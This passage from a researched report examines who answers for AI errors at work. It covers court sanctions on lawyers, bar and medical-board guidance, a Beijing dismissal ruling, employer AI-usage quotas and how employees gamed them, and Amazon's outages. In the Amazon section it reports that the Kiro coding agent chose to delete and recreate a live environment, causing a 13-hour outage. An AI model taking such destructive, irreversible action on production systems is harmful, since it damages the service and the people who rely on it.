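| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from practice before the court |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, 2026 | Removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases | $2,500, which the lawyer had to pay personally |

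In *Fletcher* the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This approach encourages lawyers to own up quickly, but it also means that those prepared to apologise face a lighter penalty for failing to check.

Charlotin's database does not separate the lawyers who drafted a document from those who signed or supervised it, so it cannot show which of them courts usually penalize. Individual cases differ. In *Mata*, the researcher, the signer and the firm shared the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who files documents in a local court for colleagues from elsewhere. This lawyer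 had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

In *Leiske* the court sanctioned the lawyer who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A policy can therefore protect a firm while leaving an individual lawyer more exposed, because the lawyer can't claim not to have known the rules. In *Lnu*, by contrast, the court also made the firm certify its filings for two years.

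It is hard to tell whether the penalties make lawyers check more. Suppose an AI-assisted brief has a 2 per cent chance of containing an invented case, a judge notices half of these, and the lawyer then pays the median penalty of $3,000. A perfect check would save the lawyer only $30 on average, less than most lawyers charge for ten minutes. Any further incentive has to come from the threat of suspension, embarrassing publicity or losing the client.

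US cases involving lawyers multiplied in the years after *Mata*, even though that case was famous. But lawyers' use of AI also grew. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, the number of cases does not show whether such a filing has become more or less likely to contain an invented citation.

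### What the American Bar Association requires

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

The committee wrote that competence requires lawyers to reasonably understand what their particular AI tool can and cannot do, though they need not be experts in AI. They must also verify its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate.

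That is a sensible way to reduce the work of checking, but a small test is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that gets 10 per cent of its summaries wrong has a 12 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a test of 20 contracts.

The committee also thought that a tool designed for legal work might need less checking, particularly if the lawyer had good experience with it. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from leading legal research tools, even though these tools look up real documents before they answer. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 case that Vaquill summarises, a lawyer admitted using one such product, CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

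Lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on permitted uses of AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff comply, and arrange training. A supervisor can therefore be at fault without having used the tool or worked on the document.

The part on fees affects who pays for checking. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent. If entering the information for a draft takes 15 minutes, the lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the result, but not for the hours the tool saved. The committee warned that keeping the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster.

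Hourly billing thus lets a lawyer pass the cost of checking to the client, while under a flat fee every hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit. Suppose a brief takes 10 hours by hand, or five with AI: one to draft and four to check. A client who expects the fee to fall by half is still paying for the checking, but one who expects it to fall by nine-tenths is paying only for the draft. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the committee's acceptance of AI but argues that its opinion "misfires" on fees.

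Opinion 512 does not require lawyers to use AI. The committee thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use it to do certain tasks competently, much as they now need email. For now, lawyers should know enough about the relevant tools to make an informed choice. Under-use is therefore not a breach in itself, but a lawyer who has never looked into the tools may already fall short. This could change as AI becomes ordinary in legal work, and Hicks, citing an industry report, says that most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work in 2026.

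### Medical boards and the duty to explain

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license US doctors, starts from a similar position. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which it adopted as guidance in April 2024, holds that the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and should be accountable for any resulting harm. According to JD Supra, the guidance is not binding, but the federation represents 71 boards with the power to discipline doctors.

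A doctor who uses AI has to be able to explain the decision either way:

- **Following the AI:** the doctor needs a reason for accepting the recommendation. Simply carrying it out may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.
- **Departing from the AI:** the doctor should write down the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. In general, the reason should be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care.

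This makes good sense as process accountability, which means holding people accountable for how they reached a decision. It might also encourage some over-reliance. A doctor may think that the AI's treatment is acceptable but that another would suit the patient slightly better. Under the guidance, that is not normally a good enough reason to override the AI. The doctor must also document any override, which takes time and creates evidence for a later complaint. Both requirements discourage overriding in roughly the way that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

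The duties begin when a doctor chooses to use AI. A doctor who doesn't use it has no recommendation to justify or rebut, so the guidance may also discourage use. The FSMB warns that doctors who underestimate AI may miss tools that would help their patients, but it treats this as a matter for education and attaches no penalty.

The FSMB accepts that some systems are too complex for doctors to explain step by step. It still expects a doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output, and to say why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. For an opaque system, the doctor may be able to do little more than describe what would make the output plausible, which explains the doctor's own reasoning rather than the system's.

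The federation says hospitals that choose AI tools should train their doctors, share reports on each tool's performance and regularly review how well it works. But the boards regulate doctors and have no general power to make hospitals do this. Payne (2024) notes in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that responsibility stays with the doctor even when an employer supplied the AI.

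An essay published by CAFE objects to making doctors fully responsible for systems that can outperform them. It cites a Microsoft study of 56 difficult published cases, in which an AI diagnosed about 80 per cent correctly and doctors about 20 per cent. Such cases are a poor guide to everyday medicine, but the objection applies whenever a tool is clearly better than its user. Someone still has to answer to the patient, yet insisting on the doctor's independent judgement could make the diagnosis worse. FSMB is now revisiting the subject through a workgroup, formed in 2026, to draft recommendations on medical AI, particularly tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

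### An insurance employee in Beijing

Most office workers have no licensing board, but their employers can discipline or dismiss them. One of the clearest rulings on AI and dismissal comes from the Chaoyang District People's Court in Beijing, which publicised the case in October 2026.

Ms Wu worked on compliance and risk as an in-house legal officer at an insurance company. In July 2024 she uploaded a spreadsheet of problems from the company's audits to an outside AI platform to analyse the data and make slides. A month later the company dismissed her for seriously breaching its information-security rules and withheld her bonuses. CCTV News' *把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* (2026) reports that she argued her department head and direct manager had repeatedly recommended the tool.

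The company replied that a legal and compliance officer had a greater duty of confidentiality than ordinary staff. Ms Wu had signed confidentiality agreements and attended security training, and the platform could keep the data and use it to improve its models. An arbitration panel cancelled the dismissal, but neither side fully accepted its decision, and both went to court.

The judges considered three matters, which Hu (2026), in *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退*, sets out in an interview with the presiding judge, Chai Xu:

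- **Intent.** The company's own rules punished only deliberate breaches. Ms Wu wanted to do her job better, and her managers' recommendations supported her account.
- **A clear rule.** The company had general confidentiality rules, but none that prohibited outside AI tools. It had given no training on them either, so it could not decide afterwards that using one was a breach.
- **Harm.** The spreadsheet summarised possible problems in a few words each, without details. The company could not prove that it was core confidential information or that the upload had caused a leak or a loss. The platform's general practice of keeping data was not enough.

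The court ordered the company to take Ms Wu back and pay her just over 46,000 yuan in lost wages, bonuses and other sums. The company appealed and lost.

The ruling gives limited protection to workers whose employers encourage AI and then punish them for using it. A company with a clear ban, proper training and a rule against careless as well as deliberate breaches would have had a much stronger case. The dispute was also about the data entered into the tool, and nobody alleged that Ms Wu had accepted a wrong output.

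In Workers' Daily's *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* (2026), Zhou Yuan, a law scholar at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says employees who pass on AI errors without reviewing them could still have to answer for the loss and might lose their jobs. Zhou wants official guidance that separates the risks of a tool the employer provides from an employee's careless checking. In the same article, He Ping, a law professor at Wuhan University of Technology, advises staff to get written permission and keep it, because a manager's oral recommendation may be hard to prove a year later.

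### How employers elsewhere decide who is at fault

In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Canadian employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe says employers should treat AI like any other work tool. When an output is wrong, they should ask whether the employee knew the policy, had training, used judgement and checked the information. An employee who did all this and still missed an error is in a different position from one who pasted the output straight into a message to a client. Discipline is appropriate for the second employee if the mistake is critical or damages the company, but Lapointe advises against automatic penalties for particular mistakes.

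Rubin, writing about Israel, puts more weight on the employer's role. Israeli law does not yet address this question explicitly, but an employer that encourages staff to use AI and benefits from the time they save may share responsibility if it set no clear rules. The Chaoyang court also considered managers' encouragement, but only as evidence of what Ms Wu intended. None of these approaches excuses a worker merely because the tool made the mistake.

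A clear rule matters less when the conduct is obviously wrong. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother. The officer asked it for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The police removed the officer from frontline duty, and the Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer misused the tool, and checking the output more closely would not have corrected that.

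Canadian HR Reporter cites an IBM survey of 8,800 employees in which 43 per cent said they were blamed when AI went wrong. Lapointe points out that workers can be blamed without being unfairly disciplined, and the survey did not establish how many of those blamed had failed to check the AI's output.

### When the signer cannot check

Making the signer responsible works well only if the signer has the time, skill and access to find the error. This approach is close to ideal for invented legal citations, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a public database and see whether the case is there. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for this.

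Subtler errors, such as false descriptions of real cases, take much longer to find than invented cases. If a brief cites 30 cases, a lawyer who spends two minutes on each can confirm in an hour that they all exist. At 20 minutes each, reading them closely enough to see whether they support the argument takes ten hours. The cases in *Leiske* were real, so a search for their names would not have exposed the false descriptions of them. If better AI models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, a larger share of the checks lawyers face will be the slow kind.

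Some signers also lack the knowledge or information they need to judge the work. A junior employee may not recognise a bad argument, and a doctor cannot inspect how a diagnostic system was trained. A few workers answer for decisions they have no power to override. Heavier penalties do not help these people find errors, but may lead them to avoid the tool or refuse to sign.

Judges can allow for these limits when they set a penalty. The magistrate judge in Delaware did so for the local counsel who received the brief at the last minute, but still found that the lawyer had broken the rules. An employee may get less consideration. Lapointe's questions about policy, training and checking would protect someone who did a proper check, but not necessarily someone whose deadline left no time for one. To judge that employee fairly, an employer would also have to ask how long the required review takes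 and how many outputs the employee had to review that day.

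## Employer targets for AI use and their effect on checking

Employers cannot easily see how carefully staff check an AI tool's output, but the software records each use, so many companies measure and reward use. A usage target is a requirement or measured goal that an employer sets for how much staff use AI. In the cost model above, it corresponds to the penalty for working by hand.

### What employers count

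*Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) describes how several large companies have tied employees' careers to their use of AI. *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (TechForge, 2026) reports a similar scheme at the bank, and the Miami Herald gives Amazon's target for AI use by its developers.

| Employer | What it looks at | What may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
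| Accenture | Weekly log-ins to AI tools by some senior staff | Promotion to leadership roles |
| KPMG | How well staff meet the firm's goals for using AI | Annual performance review |
| Meta | Each employee's "AI-driven impact" | Performance review |
| Ring, part of Amazon | A written account of how the applicant uses AI | Promotion |
| JPMorgan | How often about 65,000 engineers and technologists use AI, with labels such as "light user" and "heavy user" | Possibly performance reviews |
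| Amazon | Whether more than 80% of developers use AI each week | Officially, token counts do not affect reviews |

Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries, those working on US federal contracts and those in some joint ventures.

A log-in count does not distinguish between a manager who checks every answer, one who accepts them all unread, and one who logs in and ignores the tool. Meta and Ring ask what staff have achieved with AI, which is closer to what an employer wants to know but harder to measure. An applicant for promotion also has an incentive to describe the tool as a success. None of these measures records how many of the AI's errors an employee caught.

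Employers have a reasonable case for putting some pressure on workers to use AI, because an unused tool brings no gain. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Luria said most people won't try something new without an incentive.

Some evidence suggests that pushing workers to use AI can have a lasting effect. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school describes a study of an online education company whose sales staff had a simple AI tool for matching prospective students with trial teachers. The staff used it for only 20 per cent of the students. The researchers made some of them use it for a time, and those staff continued to use it more afterwards. When a tool works, such a push reduces under-use.

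Some of the enthusiasm for heavy AI use has come from companies that profit from it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.

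### A target of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on how staff respond to a target comes from a medical-device company in China that researchers call MedTech Corp. For *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues obtained the text and time of every query the company's staff sent to an internal AI assistant between March and December 2025.

The assistant drew on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare a hospital profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. But only 14.8 per cent of employees tried it in its first month.

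On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of the roughly 5,000 staff outside production to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff received a formal warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, if they repeatedly missed it. Gong, Li and Pu report in an earlier case note on the company that the warnings applied only to people who sent fewer than 180 queries.

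The order got many people to try the assistant. By the end of April, 46 per cent of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June 59 per cent had. About four in ten had still never sent a query, despite the threat of a fine.

Employees who did use the assistant often aimed for the target of 200 queries. In 12 per cent of the months in which an employee used it, they made exactly 200 queries, and in 95 per cent they made no more than 220. People who used the tool only when it helped would have no reason to stop at the same figure. Employees also left many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, while each of the last few days accounted for 7 or 8 per cent.

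The text of the queries gives a more direct measure of gaming. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month. They used a language model to judge whether each query concerned work, and its judgements agreed well with those of three people who labelled a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31 per cent of queries were repeated, personal or off-task. The true share of wasted queries could be higher, because the test for repetition would miss an old question with one word changed. But some employees may have repeated a question in the hope of a better answer.

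### What happened when the company halved the target

Staff complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and local branches differed in how they interpreted this. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year and 15 kept enforcing the old target through December.

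Because of this confusion, the researchers could compare employees in branches that had switched with employees in branches that had not in any month, after allowing for lasting differences between individuals. The two groups of branches had been similar before the change.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the lower target, per employee per month |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer, a fall of 30% relative to the average |
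| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer, not statistically significant |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7% higher |

Cutting the target by 100 reduced queries by only about 29 because the average employee sent about 96 a month, and many sent none. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the fall. Employees gamed the target less, but these queries still made up 18 per cent of the total under the lower target. Eleven per cent of monthly counts were now exactly 100.

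The company may have lost some useful activity. The margin of error for the change in work-related queries runs from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about 6. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch to follow its own trend over time, the estimated loss became larger and marginally significant. But the number of the most specific questions, those that scored 10 out of 10 for relevance to the employee's work, rose by 11.5 a month. Staff seem to have asked fewer vague questions and more precise ones.

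The rise in sales is the most striking result and the hardest to explain. It is based on just over 500 sales employees in eight branches, and its margin of error is from about 1 to 13 per cent. Leaving out any one branch changed the result little.

Time saved on pointless queries is unlikely to account for all of the improvement. If each of the 26 dropped queries had taken two minutes, the average employee would have gained 52 minutes a month, about half of 1 per cent of working time. The end-of-month rush may have done more harm than the lost time if it distracted salespeople while they were trying to close deals. They may also have benefited from asking better questions. Gong and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

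The researchers also could not measure the effect of introducing the target, because every branch received it on the same day. Their results support lowering a target that was too high, but do not identify the best level or show that the company would have done better without a target.

The study does not cover what happened after the assistant replied, which is the most important step for a worker who answers for errors. Gong and colleagues had logs of the questions but did not observe whether employees used the answers or how the answers affected their work, so they could not measure how well anyone checked. A salesperson could ask a precise, work-related question, paste a wrong answer into a pitch and still add one high-quality query to the company's statistics. Higher sales do not show that employees checked the answers either, since a false claim about a medical device might help to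 sell it.

Counting queries may even favour the weaker kind of check, because an employee's total rises when they ask the assistant whether it is sure but not when they open the original technical document.

### Tokenmaxxing at Amazon and Meta

People in the technology industry call the pursuit of high usage figures *tokenmaxxing*. At Amazon, an employee created a leaderboard called KiroRank that ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Roytburg relays a Financial Times report that some employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their scores. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but several employees told the newspaper they worried that managers looked at the figures anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

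Some people in both companies used AI for its own sake, even though the MedTech staff faced a fine and those at Amazon faced only a ranking that they suspected had consequences. An employer that wants to avoid this may therefore need to do more than promise that a visible score has no consequences.

Meta also had an employee-built leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics", which ranked about 85,000 workers. According to Roytburg, it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, or about 700 million for each worker. That is equivalent to more than 500 million words each, but nobody had to check that much text, because the count includes what the AI reads as well as what it writes, and an agent may read the same material many times. A token count is thus a poor guide to how much useful work was done and how much checking that work requires.

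Meta took the leaderboard down after a press report. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended the idea, saying that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is true of an excellent engineer who chose to use AI heavily, an average engineer would not necessarily become more productive by using as many tokens.

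Press reports like these show that gaming happens, but not how common it is. The Hong Kong study is better evidence of how common it is because it covers everyone's queries, including those of people who had nothing to report to the press.

### Why companies began to retreat

By the summer of 2026, several employers had started to limit the AI use they had recently encouraged. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among the companies capping it, and attributes the caps to cost. Uber reportedly used up its annual budget for one AI coding tool by April. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told ABC News that token costs for her firm's clients had doubled almost every other month. She said a company with 20,000 developers would pay $4 million a month at $200 per developer.

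Amazon closed KiroRank in May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (Tech Times UK, *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring*, 2026). The company switched to a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as AI-assisted code that ships. Marco Argenti, the technology chief at Goldman Sachs, never saw much value in tracking individuals' AI use. He watches how fast the bank's 12,000 engineers get from an idea to a working product (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*, 2026).

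Measures such as how quickly a team ships code reflect value better than token counts, since an employee cannot raise them by asking a chatbot the same question 50 times. But they do not reward checking, because a team that reviews its code thoroughly will look slower than a less careful team, at least until the less careful team has a serious failure. An employer could correct for this by also counting faults found after release, although some take months to appear.

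In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) puts the result of an engineer's work above the tools used to produce it. In the guideline, Amazon calls measures such as token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns that making such measures into targets can raise spending and encourage needless complexity. If AI does not help with a piece of work, Amazon treats that as "a finding, not a failing" and asks the engineer to document the reasons and take them to a manager.

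One condition of the double bind described earlier is that the worker cannot easily object, and Amazon has given engineers a formal way to do so. However, Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, notes that the same document recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools, and warns that people who do not adopt them are falling behind. An engineer with a good reason for avoiding AI could be among those managers are watching. Whether the guideline helps will depend on how managers treat the first few people who report that the tool did not work.

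### Does a target reduce checking?

There is good evidence that people game usage targets. The claim that targets also make people check less is an inference, and it is less straightforward than it looks.

Much of the gaming of AI-use targets creates little risk of over-reliance. An employee who sends the same question 20 times to reach a quota wastes time and money but will probably ignore the answers, so no error gets through. The risk comes from real work that employees would have done themselves but give to AI to meet a target.

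Even there, a target does not directly favour unchecked use, because an employee gets the same credit for an AI draft whether or not they read it. In the cost model, the worker under such a penalty still checked the output until a deadline made checking no longer worthwhile.

Whether employees check AI drafts then depends largely on who gets the time that AI saves. Suppose each AI draft saves 20 minutes of writing and needs 10 minutes of checking, and a target leads an employee to use AI for four more of the documents they write each day. This frees 80 minutes and adds 40 minutes of checking, so the employee can check everything and have 40 minutes left. If the manager fills the whole 80 minutes with extra work, the employee has no time for the added checking.

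A target can also push workers to use AI for tasks that are harder to check. As noted above, Anthropic's engineers preferred to delegate work they could easily verify. A worker who has used AI for all such work and is still below target has to either use it for tasks that are slow to verify or make up queries.

Employer targets could also improve checking, because people who use a tool often may learn where it fails and check those areas more carefully. Some of the MedTech employees who first tried the assistant because they were ordered to may have become better judges of its answers.

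An employer could find out which effect is larger. MedTech, for example, could have given staff in both groups of branches AI-written documents with known errors and counted how many errors each group caught. Neither the Hong Kong study nor the reports about Amazon and Meta include such a measurement.

### Amazon's outages, December 2025 to March 2026

A series of failures at Amazon involved a push to use AI, a smaller workforce and a dispute over blame. The company was aiming for most of its developers to use AI every week while it cut jobs. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026.

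The first incident was in mid-December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a system that shows customers their spending. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the tool set out to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

Amazon attributed the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual change could have the same result. It said the event was very limited and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, but it still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts are compatible, because the permissions determined how much damage anyone could do and the AI tool then did some. A senior employee, quoted in The Stack from the Financial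 Times, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the AI resolve a problem without intervening.

The newspaper also reported a second AI-related outage at AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. Roytburg reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in a single week. Treadwell asked engineers to attend a normally optional meeting about the problems. The briefing note, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning one fault affected many systems. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not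 yet fully established. The newspaper later reported that someone had removed the note's reference to AI before the meeting.

According to the Financial Times, the note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*) that it had no such requirement. In a public statement, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

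The two accounts may disagree partly because they describe different things. The briefing note concerned a pattern over several months, while Amazon's statement covered incidents from about a week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", because an engineer can write every line of a change after taking advice from a chatbot.

The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile. Amazon may have tightened review without singling out AI. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to document changes to about 335 critical systems and get two reviews before releasing them. As described, the requirement depended on the importance of the system, regardless of the tools used. That would fit Amazon's denial, but it does not explain why the note reportedly mentioned AI-assisted changes by junior staff.

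Amazon's own account of the one AI-related incident describes a clear case of over-reliance. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said in the same statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have a wider effect than it should have. The engineer erred by accepting the advice, but Amazon had supplied the tool and kept the outdated page where the tool could find it. Amazon did not indicate in its statement whether the engineer could have known that the page was out of date.

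The case does not show that usage targets or job cuts caused the outages. Engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, but Amazon disputes that link. Amazon also has not published enough detail for outsiders to compare failure rates for changes made with and without AI.

### Faster output and a few reviewers

A sign-off rule like the one the Financial Times described would move checking from many people to a few, whatever Amazon required. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which takes the reported rule as fact, says that experienced developers are shifting from building software to reviewing what a machine has built.

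AI can help every developer on a team write code faster, but it does not add senior engineers to review that code. Suppose a team with four senior engineers makes 40 code changes a week, and each of those engineers can spare five hours a week for reviews. The table alters this example one step at a time, and each step keeps the earlier alterations.

| Situation | Reviews per week | Senior hours available | Minutes per review |
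|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| AI doubles the number of changes | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| Every change needs two reviews | 160 | 20 | 7.5 |
| One senior engineer leaves | 160 | 15 | about 5.6 |

To give each review 30 minutes again, the three remaining engineers would have to spend almost 27 hours a week on reviews. If they do not have that time, they can approve code they have barely read or delay their colleagues' work. A developer who meets a usage target by producing more code gets the credit, but someone else has to check that code.

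Two hurried reviewers can find fewer errors than one careful reviewer. If a careful review finds 60 per cent of errors and a hurried one finds 35 per cent, two independent careful reviews would together find 84 per cent, but two independent hurried reviews would find only about 58 per cent. The hurried reviewers would find fewer still if each relied on the other to be thorough.

Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a sharply critical commentary, argues that extra reviews need the people Amazon has been laying off. Many of those who left in October were middle managers, so not every departure reduces the time available for review. The argument is stronger if the cuts included engineers who knew the older systems, because a reviewer needs that knowledge to spot a change that looks correct but relies on outdated information.

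Figures on the reviewing load are still indirect. Alphabet, which owns Google, told investors in February 2026 that AI agents were writing about half of its code, according to The Stack. This gives an idea of how much machine-written code a large company may have to review, but not how long its engineers spend reviewing it. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which makes staff-monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their uninterrupted, focused work fell by 9 per cent. These workers did many kinds of jobs, and other things may have changed at the same time. But careful review takes concentration, so a reviewer with less uninterrupted time may catch fewer errors even if the number of reviews stays the same.

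## Why workers avoid AI or hide that they use it

Workers often reject accurate AI output, and many who use AI hide it, even where employers press them to use it. This is partly because they doubt the tools. They also worry about what managers and colleagues think of people who use AI, and experiments suggest they have reason to worry.

### Professionals who override accurate advice

Bail judges provide some of the best evidence that professionals under-use good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, 54 per cent of those to detain, and 18 per cent overall.

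A judge who releases fewer people will usually have fewer releases go wrong, regardless of skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest-risk would have behaved. They couldn't observe this for defendants the judge had jailed, but because the court assigned cases more or less at random, they could estimate it from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

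On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, without increasing the number of people released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for serious violence while awaiting trial.

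These judges' release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright found a similar effect in Kentucky. A recommendation can strongly influence judges even if they override it too often.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists. Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of them.

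The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came partly from the same image. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease, and the radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The chance rises to 31 per cent. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, but a radiologist who counts it as new will put the chance at 64 per cent.

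Under-reliance, or giving the AI too little weight, wastes part of its benefit. Counting the same evidence twice can make a diagnosis worse than it would be without AI. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's estimates helped when it was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

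### Algorithm aversion and its rivals

Researchers often call the under-use of good algorithmic advice *algorithm aversion*, a term associated with a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) cites that paper as evidence that people may overreact to a single poor recommendation. For example, a doctor who sees a diagnostic aid miss an obvious fracture might stop using it, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the doctor does.

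The term describes behaviour that could have several causes. Some people are overconfident in their own judgement. Others may respect the advice but combine it badly with what they already know, as the radiologists did. People may also reject advice they believe is right because of the consequences they would face if it were wrong. Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that recommendations can change those consequences.

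Different causes call for different responses. An overconfident worker might learn from seeing their own error rate next to the tool's. That comparison may not help a worker who fears the consequences of following the tool, because they may already know that it is more accurate.

Almog, who worked on the tennis study described earlier, tested whether workers also avoid AI because of how using it makes them look.

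### Using AI in front of an evaluator

In July 2025 Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories such as dog, boat and chair. The workers chose a category, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. Almog told them that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, which was better than any of them managed alone.

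Each worker earned $10. Almog promised to invite 30 per cent of them back at double the pay, with the help of scores from a human resources specialist. The workers knew what the specialist would see, which depended on the condition to which Almog had randomly assigned them:

- In the private condition, the specialist saw only how many of the worker's final answers were right.
- In the public condition, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
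- In the third condition, the specialist saw both figures and received an assurance that all the workers had passed a screening and had good records on Upwork.

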